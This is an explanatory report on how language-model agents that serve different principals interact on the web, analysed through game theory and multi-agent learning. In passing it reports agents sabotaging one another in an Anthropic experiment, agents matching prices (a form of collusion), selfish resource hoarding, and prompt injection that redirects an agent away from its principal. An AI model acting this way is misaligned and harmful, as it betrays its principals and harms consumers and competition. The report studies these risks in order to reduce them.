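# Language-model agents with separate goals on the open web: how to analyse their interaction and judge its risks

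## What it means for language-model agents with separate goals to meet on the web

A language-model agent is a language model connected to tools and memory so that it can carry out tasks as well as write text. People use such agents to compare products, sort mail, book appointments and pay for things. Companies use them to answer customers and run parts of their business. As both uses grow, agents that work for different people or companies come into contact. For example, a shopper's agent asks a shop's agent for a price, two assistants try to book the same appointment, or a research agent reads a page that another agent wrote. The outcome depends on all the agents involved, so testing one agent alone cannot show whether an encounter will go well. Researchers who study these encounters borrow from game theory, machine learning and computer security.

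### Agents, principals and goals

*Trust Issues Could Make or Break Agentic Commerce* (Stewart Gloster, Dhamani and colleagues, 2026) describes how most current agents work. Software passes the user's request to the model, with standing instructions, profile data, memory and third-party material as context. The model's output may include a call to a tool. Running that call has an effect outside the model, such as sending a search query, opening a file or executing a script.

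An agent's principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, uses the word for individuals, groups and any other entity that an agent might serve. An agent's goal is the outcome toward which its instructions and training direct its actions. Instructions rarely specify that outcome fully. In an example from Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), a user asks an agent to buy new shoes but also cares about size, budget and delivery time. An agent that takes the order literally may buy shoes the user doesn't want.

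Two agents most obviously have separate goals when they serve different users who want different things. The operator, the company that configures and runs an agent, also adds its own instructions. A shop, for example, has reason to tell its sales agent to protect the margin that a shopper's agent is trying to reduce. An operator's interests can even influence an agent that nominally serves the user. Stewart Gloster and colleagues warn that designers often reduce users' interests to measures such as engagement or completed purchases, which can favour sellers and platforms.

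Training can also make models differ. Reinforcement learning lets a system act, scores the result with a number called the reward, and adjusts the system to make actions that led to higher scores more likely. Developers apply it to language models, so two models can differ in how hard they bargain or how readily they trust a stranger because their training rewarded different behaviour.

Agents that run on the same model can still have different goals. Anthropic ordered three copies of one model to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, and told none of them about the others. Each order was legitimate, but finishing any one job meant undoing the other two, and the copies soon began sabotaging one another.

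An agent's co-players are all the other agents whose actions affect how well it does, including partners, rivals and agents with which it has never exchanged a message. An agent and most of its co-players on the web are in a mixed-motive setting, where their goals are neither identical nor wholly opposed. For example, a shopper's agent and a shop's agent both prefer a sale to no sale, but they disagree about the price. Hammond and colleagues hold that the vast majority of strategic interactions in the real world are of this type.

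### How agents meet

The most obvious way for two agents to meet is by messaging each other directly. In The Business Times' *When AI agents haggle, who gets stuck with the bill?*, a columnist's agent, Meta's Muse, finds a cheaper plan at the columnist's internet provider, then offers to phone the provider's hotline, ask for the retention team and try to lower the bill. If the provider uses an agent to answer that hotline, the two agents would negotiate with each other.

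A marketplace or platform puts a third party, its owner, between the agents. The owner decides who may list goods, what participants see of one another's offers and whether they can talk. Agents there can influence each other without exchanging messages, because they can see the prices their competitors post. In one of Anthropic's pricing experiments, agents that no longer had a direct channel still matched prices to the penny through a public listings board.

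Agents also meet when they draw on the same limited resource, such as appointments, stock, bandwidth or places in a queue for computing jobs. This can happen without any of them detecting the others. Hammond and colleagues give the low-stakes example of an assistant that could reserve a table at every restaurant in town within minutes and let its user decide later which booking to keep.

Finally, one agent can leave text that another reads. The text can be a product review, a forum post or a web page. It can also be the short message attached to a change in code, which Anthropic's agents used to apologise and arrange truces. The author and reader need not be active at the same time, and the reader often cannot tell who wrote the text or why. A hostile author can exploit this through prompt injection, placing text in an agent's input that makes it follow someone other than its principal.

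These routes leave different records for anyone investigating an encounter afterwards. A negotiation by message leaves a transcript on each side, while a rush of agents to a booking system leaves a log of requests, from which the investigator has to work out which agents were reacting to which and whom they were acting for.

### Strangers and teams

Agents that one firm runs as a team also send messages, share resources and read each other's notes, but the firm can intervene in the whole team. Anthropic, for example, started 45 agents to look for software vulnerabilities. It gave them all the same prompt and each its own virtual machine. The agents coordinated on a shared forum, and a separate arbiter agent made the final decision on each submission. If two of the agents got in each other's way, Anthropic could rewrite the prompt, change the arbiter's job or stop the run.

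No single owner controls all the agents on the open web, so nobody can give them all new instructions. The agents have no shared history and often cannot learn one another's instructions. Entry is free or nearly free, so the population can include agents built to exploit the others. Hammond and colleagues conclude that when self-interested parties develop their agents independently, an intervention is unlikely to help if it requires every agent to use the same learning algorithm or alters the agents' objectives.

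In Anthropic's experience, current agents cooperate efficiently when they can treat one another as tools with defined inputs and outputs, but struggle with long-lived peers that have goals of their own and no clear rank. People in that position rely on reputation, contracts and courts, whereas agents enter the market, in Anthropic's words, with "no reputation to lose, no court to appeal to". Boulanin, Blanchard and Lopes da Silva of SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, pointed out in 2025 that there was also no framework that required or enabled laboratories to examine how their agents interact with those of other laboratories.

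### What was in use by late 2026

Agents with no prior connection need a common way to find, address and pay one another. Companies built much of this between late 2024 and 2026 as protocols, which are published rules for how software exchanges requests and replies.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic launched in November 2024, standardises how an agent connects to tools, data and services. Its current specification dates from 28 July 2026, and the project's blog listed no newer one in late November. The main change, according to the announcement of that version (Model Context Protocol, 2026), was to drop sessions. Each request is now self-contained and carries the protocol version and the client's identity, so any copy of a server can answer it. The same announcement reports close to half a billion downloads a month for the main development kits. That figure shows how widely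 developers build on MCP, but it does not count meetings between agents of different owners, most of which would need more than a connection to a tool.

The Agent2Agent (A2A) protocol covers those meetings directly. An agent's operator publishes an "agent card", a structured description of what the agent can do and how to reach it. Another agent reads the card and hands over a task. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026), Google launched A2A in April 2025 and donated it to the Linux Foundation, IBM's competing protocol merged into it that August, and the first stable version followed in March 2026. In August 2026 A2A moved to the Agentic AI Foundation, a neutral host within the Linux Foundation that also looks after MCP. Version 1.0 added signed cards, which let a reader check cryptographically whose agent it has found. A signature is not evidence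 of how the agent behaves, though, and A2A does not describe what a vendor's agent does inside its own process, as an explainer from the Agentic AI Foundation points out.

Payment has no single standard. OpenAI and the payments company Stripe developed the Agentic Commerce Protocol. Search Engine Journal's *Selling To AI* reports that they also launched Instant Checkout, a way to buy inside ChatGPT, in September 2025, and that Google and Shopify presented a rival protocol, the Universal Commerce Protocol, in January 2026. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) adds payment authorisation to A2A. By April 2026 it had more than 60 supporters in payments and finance, according to Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026). The Universal Commerce Protocol can use AP2 to capture cryptographic evidence that the user consented to a purchase.

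A2A is used in production, but unevenly, and lists of its supporters are poor evidence of that use. Huawei has made it the standard link between Celia, the assistant built into its operating system, and the agents inside individual apps. Tencent's WeChat is among the first large apps to connect to phone makers' assistants in this way. Supply-chain and financial firms also use A2A. But the named cases are mostly integrations between companies that already know each other, rather than encounters between strangers' agents on the open web.

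Shopping by consumer agents has developed more slowly than company announcements suggested. OpenAI's Instant Checkout struggled, according to Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (2026). OpenAI tried again on 13 November 2026 with a wallet that lets agents pay without access to the user's card details. It is available at first only to Pro subscribers in the United States, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026). The Paypers' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet for agent payments* explains that the user reviews the items and the total, then approves each purchase with a check such as a fingerprint scan. OpenAI expects to let agents buy without that approval, within limits set in advance, only later. *The road to agentic commerce* (Vorniceanu, 2026) reports the research firm Forrester's view that agentic payments, strictly speaking, did not exist in late 2025,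 because an agent must start and complete a true agentic payment with no human step. The wallet does not meet that standard either, since the user must approve each purchase.

Agents' free entry to the open web has exceptions where money changes hands, because retailers and payment networks set their own terms. The Polish article *OpenAI i Google pozwalają agentom AI płacić za zakupy* reports that Google began rolling out purchases inside its search and Gemini apps in Canada on 4 November. It also reports that Walmart had announced a gateway built on MCP and separate profiles for customers' agents. These profiles require approval of every purchase by default and offer optional spending limits, with 50, 100 and 200 dollars given as examples. Amazon blocked Meta's Muse from its shop, and Mastercard requires agents to register and pass verification before they transact on its network.

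The sums that agents spend on the web are still small. Digiday's *In Graphic Detail* (2026) cites a forecast by the market researcher eMarketer that agents will complete 1.44 billion dollars of US online retail sales from end to end in 2026. It also cites a survey by the identity company Okta in which 31% of consumers said they were likely to let an agent finish a purchase without review. In most of these purchases, the agent uses the checkout on an ordinary website rather than dealing with another agent. Companies have begun to deploy their own agents to deal with customers, which Stewart Gloster and colleagues see as the early foundations of exchange between agents. Free bargaining between agents of different principals is documented mainly in experiments, such as Anthropic's Project Deal. Anyone judging the risks of the open web in late 2026 therefore has to extrapolate largely from laboratory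 results to a setting that is only starting to exist.

### Three ways an encounter can fail

Hammond and colleagues sort failures by two questions: do we want these agents to cooperate, and how do their goals relate?

| Agents' goals | Cooperation wanted | Cooperation unwanted |
|---|---|---|
| Identical | Miscoordination | Collusion |
| Mixed | Conflict | Collusion |
| Wholly opposed | None: any gain for one is a loss for another | Collusion |

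Miscoordination is failure to cooperate although the agents share a goal. Their goals must be identical, as for teammates who win or lose together, rather than merely symmetrical, as for rivals seeking a prize that only one can win. In an experiment for their report, Hammond and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of GPT-3.5 on the American rule of pulling to the right for emergency vehicles and another on an Indian rule of pulling to the left, then had the two respond to the same road scenes. Although both had the goal of letting the ambulance through, the pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, against 2 of 40 for models without the fine-tuning. These were weak models by the standards of 2026, and Hammond and colleagues expect this kind of failure to diminish as agents get better at communicating.

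Conflict is any outcome of a mixed-motive setting that lies off the Pareto frontier, the set of outcomes in which no agent can be made better off without making another worse off. This definition is broader than everyday usage because it does not require hostility. In the internet bill example, suppose the customer will leave at any price above 50 dollars a month, and the provider gains from keeping the customer at any price above 30. Every price between the two is on the frontier, because changing it helps one side and hurts the other. If the talks fail and the customer leaves, both are worse off than they would have been at 40, so the outcome counts as conflict. A deal at 49 does not count, even if the customer's agent bargained badly, because the customer's loss is the provider's gain. One-sided bargains therefore have to be measured separately.

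Collusion is cooperation between agents where it is unwanted, such as price-fixing between competitors. Hammond and colleagues do not divide this column by goals, and its bottom cell is nearly empty because two agents with wholly opposed goals have nothing to gain from helping each other. Collusion can arise without any developer intending it, since agents may learn that it benefits them. Whether cooperation is unwanted also depends on whose point of view is taken. Shops may be pleased when their agents keep prices high, but customers object and the practice conflicts with competition law. One shop's agent can belong in two cells at the same time, if it is in conflict with a buyer's agent over a lost sale and colluding with a competing shop's agent.

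Hammond and colleagues think that more capable agents could make conflict and collusion worse, because these problems, unlike miscoordination, come from the agents' incentives. Their grid leaves out failures that have little to do with goals, where an agent is incompetent or somebody has attacked it. They cover those failures under a separate list of risk factors, which includes private information, network structure and weak security.

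### Why aligning each agent with its principal is not enough

Safety work on a single agent usually aims for alignment, which Hammond and colleagues define as ensuring that the agent acts according to its principal's values and preferences. Their central claim is that aligning every agent would still not prevent conflict. An aligned agent pursues its principal's interests, so when the principals' interests differ, their agents' goals differ too.

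Even if both agents in the internet bill example are faithful, they can fail to reach a deal that both principals wanted. Neither agent knows the other side's limit, so each can reasonably ask for more than it needs. The customer's agent might insist on 32 dollars and the provider's agent on 48. If neither gives way, the customer leaves. Inspecting either agent by itself would reveal no fault, because each was trying to get its principal a good price.

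Hammond and colleagues also make a stronger claim, that capable, aligned agents with arbitrarily similar objectives may still produce arbitrarily disastrous outcomes. This means that alignment does not rule out disaster, but it leaves open how often disaster would follow. Agents might well do better than the people they replace. Hammond and colleagues grant that AI systems could search through more possible settlements, monitor agreements and act as mediators. But they also point out that many principals will adopt agents to gain an advantage over someone else, and that agents can pursue that advantage at great speed and scale. They add that agents can do little for principals who are bitterly opposed, beyond not being deployed, though they regard purely opposed interests as rare. In most disputes some of the loss can be avoided, and whether agents avoid it depends on their ability to cooperate,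 which alignment with one principal does not provide.

The claim depends heavily on what "alignment" means. Some writers also require an aligned system to do what is good or beneficial. Such an agent might offer 40 dollars at once and tell the truth about its limit, and the claim would be much weaker for a population of them. But principals choose their agents, and a customer who pays eight dollars a month more because their agent behaves this way can switch to one that bargains harder.

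## Describing an encounter between agents as a game

Whether a principal gains by switching to an agent that bargains harder depends on how the other side's agent responds. Game theory is the mathematical study of such situations, called games, in which each party's result depends on what the others choose. To describe an encounter as a game, an analyst must state who is involved, what they can do and what they want. This description alone can reveal a likely bad outcome before anyone runs a test.

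*Game-Theoretic Lens on LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Hao, Ding and colleagues, 2026) sorts research on interacting language models by four elements of a game: players, strategies, payoffs and information. Agents on the web act over time, so the analyst also needs to know how their actions change the world.

### Writing the encounter down

Five questions cover what the analyst needs.

1. Who are the agents, and for whom does each one act? The list should include every co-player. It also settles whose losses count, because the model ignores anyone who is missing from it.
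2. What does each agent observe? This includes messages, public pages and the agent's own memory. What an agent cannot see often matters more, such as who holds the tables that a booking site shows as taken.
3. What can each agent do? An assistant that can cancel a booking for free is in a different game from one that cannot.
4. How do the agents' actions together change the world? The answer includes the platform's rules and any element of chance.
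5. What is each agent rewarded for? The analyst gives every outcome a number that stands for how good it is for the agent's principal.

A convenient example is the assistant Hammond and colleagues imagined, which reserves a table at every restaurant in town. Suppose two assistants book for two diners who have never met. Each can hold one table, or hold several and cancel all but one shortly before dinner.

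The standard form for the five answers is the partially observable stochastic game. A stochastic game is a model in which several agents act over time, their joint actions change the state of the world, and each receives its own reward. Shapley introduced it in 1953, as *Revisiting Parameter Sharing in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) recounts. "Partially observable" means that an agent may see only part of the state. Written as a tuple, an ordered list of parts, the game is

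G = (N, S, b₀, {Aᵢ}, T, {Ωᵢ}, {Oᵢ}, {Rᵢ}, d)

The subscript i stands for one agent, and the braces mean that there is one such item for every agent.

| Symbol | Meaning | In the restaurant example |
|---|---|---|
| N | The set of agents | Assistants 1 and 2 |
| S | The possible states of the world | Every pattern of bookings across the town |
| b₀ | The probability of each starting state | All tables free, for certain |
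| Aᵢ | The actions open to agent i | Hold one table, or hold several |
| T | The probability that a joint action (one action from each agent) moves the world from one state to another | The booking system's rules, including who wins if both ask for the last table |
| Ωᵢ | The observations agent i can receive | Lists of free tables and the assistant's own confirmations |
| Oᵢ | The probability of each observation, given the new state and the joint action | The site shows that a table has gone, but not to whom |
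| Rᵢ | The reward to agent i for a joint action in a given state | How good the evening is for that assistant's diner |
| d | The discount factor, between 0 and 1: the weight of the next round relative to the present one | How much the next dinner counts today |

An agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action based on what it has observed. *Bridging the Gap between Partially Observable Stochastic Games and Sparse POMDP Methods* (2024) defines a policy as a function from the agent's history of actions and observations to a probability for each action. For a language-model agent, the history is whatever text the software gives the language model. The game model assumes that each agent tries to maximise its expected total reward, where a reward t rounds from now is multiplied by d to the power t.

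A platform can often change the observation function easily. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a textbook-style overview, points out that the environment determines what each observation includes and may leave out the other agents' actions. If a booking site showed an account name beside every held table, the actions and rewards would stay the same, but the assistants could tell which accounts had been hoarding tables.

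### One evening

If the assistants meet once and choose at the same time, the tuple reduces to a table of payoffs. The numbers are illustrative. The first number in each cell is assistant 1's payoff and the second is assistant 2's.

| | Assistant 2 holds one | Assistant 2 holds several |
|---|---|---|
| **Assistant 1 holds one** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Assistant 1 holds several** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If each assistant holds one table, both diners eat somewhere they like. If only one assistant holds several, its diner can wait until the evening to choose, which is slightly better for that diner than holding one table, but the other diner finds the good places full. If both assistants hold several, each blocks tables the other wanted.

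A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own strategy. In symbols, Uᵢ(σᵢ\*, σ₋ᵢ\*) ≥ Uᵢ(σᵢ, σ₋ᵢ\*) for every agent i and every alternative strategy σᵢ, where U is the expected payoff, the star marks the equilibrium strategies, and −i means all agents except i. If assistant 2 holds one table, assistant 1 gets 4 by holding several tables and 3 by holding one. If assistant 2 holds several, assistant 1 gets 2 by holding several and 1 by holding one. So assistant 1 does better by holding several whatever assistant 2 does, and the same is true for assistant 2. The only equilibrium is therefore for both to hold several, which gives them 2 each.

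That outcome is off the Pareto frontier, because both diners would be better off at (3,3), so it counts as conflict in Hammond and colleagues' sense. The case is a social dilemma, in which each agent gains by acting selfishly but all do worse if everyone does. With two agents and payoffs in this order, it is the Prisoner's Dilemma, where holding one table is "cooperating" and holding several is "defecting".

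The argument depends on the word "alone", but two assistants built on the same model may not choose independently. Hammond and colleagues describe the view, defended by some decision theorists, that an agent facing a near-copy of itself should treat its own choice as evidence of the other's. If p is the probability that the two choose alike, then holding one table has an expected payoff of 3p + 1(1 − p), and holding several has an expected payoff of 2p + 4(1 − p). Holding one is better when p exceeds 0.75. Other decision theorists reject this reasoning because neither choice causes the other. An assistant on the open web also may not know which model it is facing.

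### Meeting again

Repetition gives the assistants a reason for restraint. Suppose they compete for tables every week and both follow a rule of permanent retaliation, holding one table until the other holds several and then holding several for ever. An assistant that breaks the rule gains 1 this week (4 instead of 3) and loses 1 in every later week (2 instead of 3). If a payoff next week is worth d times the same payoff today, the later losses are worth d + d² + d³ + … = d/(1 − d) today. Restraint is at least as good as breaking the rule if that sum is at least 1, which requires d to be at least 0.5.

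The discount factor, d, combines patience with the chance of meeting again. If a diner cares as much about next week as this one, but their assistant has only a 60% chance of facing the same rival again, d is 0.6. Restraint also requires that the game have no known last round. In a known final week, neither assistant has a future round to consider, so both hoard. Neither then has a reason to hold back in the week before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier week.

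A high d makes restraint possible but not certain. Hoarding every week remains an equilibrium at any value of d, because an assistant that is the only one to show restraint gets 1 instead of 2. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, note that agents that learn separately have trouble reaching cooperative equilibria even where they exist. A high d can also sustain collusion between competing shops.

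Language models do not always give future rounds the weight they should. *SODE* (2026) tested reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, and found that they often calculated the value of a single round and defected, which left them worse off. When the prompt stressed the long run, a reasoning model cooperated more steadily with a generous partner. The same prompt change made little systematic difference to a model trained only to follow instructions. Two assistants that meet every week may therefore behave as if d were zero, even when the setting implies a d of 0.9. An analyst should calculate d from the setting and check separately whether the agents act on it.

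### When a defector can return under a new name

Permanent retaliation requires the victim to know whom to punish. Suppose now that the assistants belong to a large population and meet different partners each week. After each defection, the others recognise the defector with probability r and hold several tables against it from then on. Otherwise they fail to connect it with what it did and treat it as a newcomer, with the restraint they show to any stranger. Defecting still gains 1 today, but the expected loss is now only r × d/(1 − d). Restraint therefore needs

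r ≥ (1 − d)/d

At d = 0.9 the threshold for r is 0.11, so a small risk of lasting exposure is enough to stop the hoarding. At d = 0.6 the threshold rises to 0.67. Below d = 0.5, no value of r is high enough, even if every agent is identified perfectly.

The low figure at d = 0.9 holds only if every later partner learns of an exposed defection. Separate, incomplete records deter defection much less than a single shared one. If each later partner has its own separate chance r of knowing about the defection, as when each consults an incomplete list, the defector does best to keep hoarding, which earns 4 from partners who don't know and 2 from those who do. Restraint then does at least as well as hoarding only if r ≥ 1/(2d), which is 0.56 at d = 0.9 and 0.83 at d = 0.6.

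For a fully anonymous agent, r is zero, so restraint is not worthwhile however patient its principal is. An agent that can change its name for free is in nearly the same position, because it can keep the name while its record is good and drop it after a defection. Such agents can meet every day for years and still play each encounter as if it were the only one. Recognition requires only a link between an agent's past and present acts, not a legal name. In Weis and colleagues' experiments, agents received no identifiers and worked out what kind of partner they faced from its moves over 100 rounds, but assistants that meet briefly have far less evidence to use.

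Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, modelled this problem in an online community where players meet random partners and a fixed share of them leaves each round, replaced by newcomers. Their payoffs are the restaurant payoffs minus 2, which leaves incentives unchanged. With fixed names, players can sustain full cooperation by punishing only the offender, as long as no more than half the population leaves each round. This matches the threshold of d = 0.5, because the chance of staying acts as the discount factor. The scheme fails if players can freely change names, because an offender can return as a newcomer.

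Friedman and Resnick considered two ways to restore cooperation without fixed names. In the first, everyone defects after any defection by anybody, but in a large population a single mistake would then end cooperation for all. The second is sturdier and makes newcomers "pay their dues" by accepting defection from established players until they have a record. Fewer players then want a new name, because they would have to go through this again. If a tenth of the population leaves each round, the average restaurant payoff under this rule is about 2.95 instead of 3. Friedman and Resnick prove that, in large populations with occasional mistakes and a turnover below 30% a round, no equilibrium does noticeably better. The rule also penalises honest newcomers, who on the web would include everyone who uses an assistant for the first time.

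People behave much as this theory predicts. Kamei, an economist at Durham University, let subjects in repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas choose whether to show their identities. Enough of them hid when hiding was free that cooperation failed, but almost all showed themselves and cooperated when hiding had a cost. An identity system for agents could therefore work without forcing anyone to register, as long as staying anonymous costs enough.

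### Changing the payoffs

The dilemma depends on the order of the four payoffs in the table, and fairly small changes in the setting can alter that order. Suppose restaurants charge for late cancellations, and the charge lowers a diner's payoff by f. Holding several tables is then worth 4 − f or 2 − f. If f is more than 1, holding one table is better whatever the other assistant does, even if the two are anonymous and never meet again.

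Suppose instead that restaurants cancel everything when both assistants hoard, so that the bottom right cell becomes (0,0). This game is called Chicken. It has an equilibrium in which assistant 1 hoards and assistant 2 does not, and another with the roles reversed. Both lie on the frontier, but they are incompatible. If each assistant plays its part in the equilibrium it prefers, both hoard and neither diner gets a table. Hammond and colleagues list such clashes between several reasonable solutions as a separate cause of conflict.

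In a pure coordination game, the agents get the same reward as each other in every outcome. If both diners belong to one household that cares about the sum of the two evenings, each assistant's reward is 6 when both hold one table, 5 when only one hoards and 4 when both do. Hoarding always lowers the reward, so both hold one table. But agents with a shared goal can still fail to coordinate. Suppose two friends want to eat together at either of two equally good restaurants, and their assistants must book separate seats without talking. Each gets 3 if they pick the same place and 0 if they don't. Choosing at random works half the time. In a similar game in *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a benchmark that uses games to study safety risks, models that could see the payoffs succeeded 85% of the time by settling on options that naturally stand out.

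The game becomes pure competition if the 4 and the 1 stay the same but both other cells give each diner 2.5, as if hoarding only moved good tables from one diner to the other. Every cell now adds up to 5. Both assistants still hold several tables, but nothing is wasted, every outcome is on the frontier, and there is no conflict to prevent. Because the assistants also hoard in the original dilemma, an analyst could not tell the two games apart by watching their behaviour. Only the payoffs differ, so the analyst has to find out what the principals gain and lose.

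### Limits of the model, and the replies

**Unknown or vague goals.** An assistant seldom knows how much the other diner values a choice of restaurants. Game theory usually handles this by giving each player a private "type" drawn from a known distribution. According to *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), this approach fails for language-model agents because the same model ranks outcomes differently when the prompt is worded differently.

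Experiments support the complaint. *Same Game, Different Story* (2026) compared how three models played four games when the payoffs stayed fixed but the story changed. Cooperation was about 31 percentage points higher when the story was about friends sharing than when it was about business. This estimate was reconstructed from published results, not new trials, and has already been reduced by 30% as a precaution. In theory, multiplying every payoff by the same positive number should change nothing, but *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) reports that it changes how much models cooperate. In *GT-HarmBench*, showing models numerical payoffs made them more self-interested. Given only the payoffs of 490 Prisoner's Dilemmas, the vast majority of models chose the Nash equilibrium. An evaluator who shows assistants the restaurant payoffs may therefore see more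 hoarding than one who asks them to book dinner.

The payoff table still shows what the principals stand to gain or lose, since their stakes stay the same when the prompt changes. How a particular model responds to those stakes has to be tested separately. *The Deterministic Horizon* also proposes a fix, which is to include the prompt in the model of the agent and link each prompt to a range of possible preferences.

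**Instructions that miss the principal's interest.** If an instruction leaves out part of what the diner wants, such as avoiding cancellation fees, the analyst needs separate sets of rewards for what the assistant pursues and what the diner wants. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (2024) makes this separation and formalises Hammond and colleagues' warning about aligned agents by showing that, even when every principal controls its agent perfectly, the principals' loss in the only Nash equilibrium can be arbitrarily large.

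Telling agents to pursue something other than their principals' true objectives can also help. Hammond and colleagues cite work by Oesterheld and Conitzer showing that this can, in some cases, guarantee an improvement for everyone. If both diners told their assistants that a choice of restaurants was worthless, both would hold one table and get 3. But each diner would gain by secretly giving the honest instruction, so unless they can check each other's instructions, they face the same dilemma when choosing what to tell their assistants. *Reasoning and Behavioral Equilibria in LLM-Nash Games* (Zhu, 2025) models this choice formally by treating prompts as strategies, so an equilibrium is a set of prompts rather than a set of actions.

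**Free-form language.** The table has only two actions, but an assistant can write anything. Even a model restricted to a single token (a word or piece of a word) has far more possible outputs than the game has moves. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) translates each output into an action and gives unusable answers a separate penalty. A second language model could translate longer replies. *Steering Language Models with Game-Theoretic Solvers* (2024) turns whole dialogues into formal games that equilibrium-finding software can handle. In three kinds of dialogue, models with access to the software produced better replies than those without it.

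Describing an encounter as a game always leaves something out. If one assistant writes "I'll hold one table if you will", the message doesn't change the payoffs, and a purely selfish recipient would still hoard tables. But *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025) reports that talking helps agents cooperate. An analyst who expects promises, threats or lies to matter should therefore include messages among the game's actions.

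**Agents that enter and leave.** The tuple fixes the set of agents at the start. *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (2017), a survey, found the same assumption in nearly all the work it covered. *PLATO* (2026) distinguishes three ways in which a system can be open: agents come and go, tasks appear and disappear, or the agents' own goals and abilities change. In the restaurant example, a third assistant could sign up, a restaurant could add a late sitting and an operator could replace the model behind assistant 2, all within a week. The analyst can list every agent that might turn up and include in the state whether each one is present, but the list soon becomes long. Friedman and Resnick's constant rate of turnover is simpler and often good enough, but it covers only agents coming and going. A new model behind an old name is harder to handle, because others still rely on a record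 that describes the old model.

**Agents that don't maximise expected reward.** These limits raise the question of whether equilibrium predicts the behaviour of language models at all. In *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, Kang (2026) concedes that such agents do not maximise expected reward and that the experimental record is mixed, but proves that they need not maximise it to approach equilibrium. In the proof, each agent keeps a set of guesses about the other's strategy, updates their probabilities after every round, picks one at random in proportion to its probability and plans a best response to it. If the true strategy is among the guesses and the agents can learn enough from play, their behaviour in an endlessly repeated game eventually comes close to a Nash equilibrium. The result also holds when each agent learns its own payoffs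 only through noisy private experience.

Kang tested the idea with copies of one model, Qwen 3.5-27B, in five repeated games, and the results matched the theory. Unfamiliar agents on the web are a harder case, since an agent's true strategy may not be among those the others consider possible. The theorem also guarantees a stable outcome, but not a good one. Two assistants that hoard every week are already at an equilibrium. Kang shows that agents which predict only the next move and respond to it settle into an equilibrium of the single round, which in the restaurant game means that both hoard. Whether real models do better may depend on their provider and generation. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) used 38 games, including a Prisoner's Dilemma that differs from the restaurant table only in giving the exploited player 0 instead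 of 1. Cooperation differed across both providers and model generations, so a diner's result could change when either assistant gets an update.

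## Predicting how agents adapt to one another

Agents on the web change their strategies as developers retrain them, operators rewrite their prompts, and the models adjust to what they read in a conversation. The payoff table of the restaurant game shows which outcomes are stable, but not how agents reach a stable outcome or which one they reach when there are several. Multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL), the study of agents that each learn from reward while the others learn too, addresses both questions.

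### Two assistants that learn separately

The simplest method in MARL is independent learning, in which each agent runs a single-agent learning algorithm on its own reward and treats the other agents as part of the environment. A common algorithm is policy gradient, which adjusts the numbers, called parameters, that determine the agent's policy. It estimates how a slight increase in each parameter would change the expected reward, then moves each parameter a small step in the direction that raises the expected reward.

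Suppose each restaurant assistant has a single parameter. Assistant 1 holds one table with probability p and several with probability 1 − p, and assistant 2 holds one with probability q. Weighting the four payoffs by their probabilities gives assistant 1 an expected payoff of

V₁ = 3pq + p(1 − q) + 4(1 − p)q + 2(1 − p)(1 − q) = 2 − p + 2q

By symmetry, assistant 2 expects V₂ = 2 − q + 2p.

V₁ falls at a rate of 1 as p rises, whatever q is, so every update lowers p and assistant 1 always learns to hold several tables. V₁ rises at a rate of 2 as q rises, so assistant 1 gains twice as much from the other assistant's restraint as it loses from its own. But assistant 1 cannot adjust q, so this gain never enters its update. If the assistants start at p = q = 1, p and q both fall to zero and each assistant's payoff drops from 3 to 2.

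Learning can make both assistants worse off in a single step. If each lowers its probability by 0.1, each gains 0.1 from its own change but loses 0.2 from the other's. Each update was correct for the opponent the assistant had just faced, but that opponent changed at the same time.

Researchers call this problem non-stationarity. Standard single-agent algorithms assume that the environment follows fixed rules, which isn't true when it contains other learners. This hardly matters in the one-evening restaurant game, because hoarding is the better choice against any opponent. It matters much more when the assistants meet every week, because restraint is the best reply to an assistant that retaliates, while hoarding is the best reply to one that always hoards. A strategy learned last month can therefore be wrong if the other assistant has since changed. The assistants may also never settle on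 stable strategies. In *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) trained independent learners on a game in which one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. Each player drifted towards a predictable strategy, the other learned to exploit it, and the cycle continued.

Independent learners can end up cooperating in a repeated dilemma. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026) finds that two learners in the Prisoner's Dilemma can reach high cooperation, low cooperation or full defection, depending on how fast they learn and how heavily they weigh future rewards.

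### Working out whose action earned the reward

Credit assignment is the problem of working out which agent's action produced a result. If both diners belong to one household and the assistants share a reward, that reward falls from 6 to 5 when one assistant hoards, but its value alone doesn't show which one. With separate rewards, assistant 1's payoff changes by 2 with the other's choice and by only 1 with its own, so over a few evenings the other's behaviour can still easily hide the effect of assistant 1's own choice.

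The owner of a whole team can reduce this problem by training the agents with software that sees all their observations, actions and rewards. After release, each agent acts on its own observations alone. The owner can also reward every agent for the team's result. Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) did this in *Avalon-M1* with a model of 120 billion parameters. One copy acted as chief executive and hired up to eight others as specialists, and the copies coordinated through a message board. Every token they wrote received the same credit, based on the organisation's total reward, with no estimate of individual contributions. The average score on 16 benchmarks outside the training set still rose from 46.3% to 51.8%. Credit assignment may therefore be a smaller obstacle for large teams than researchers had feared. The developers of Kimi K2.5, an earlier system, had trained only the coordinating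 agent and frozen the rest because they expected ambiguous credit to make training unstable.

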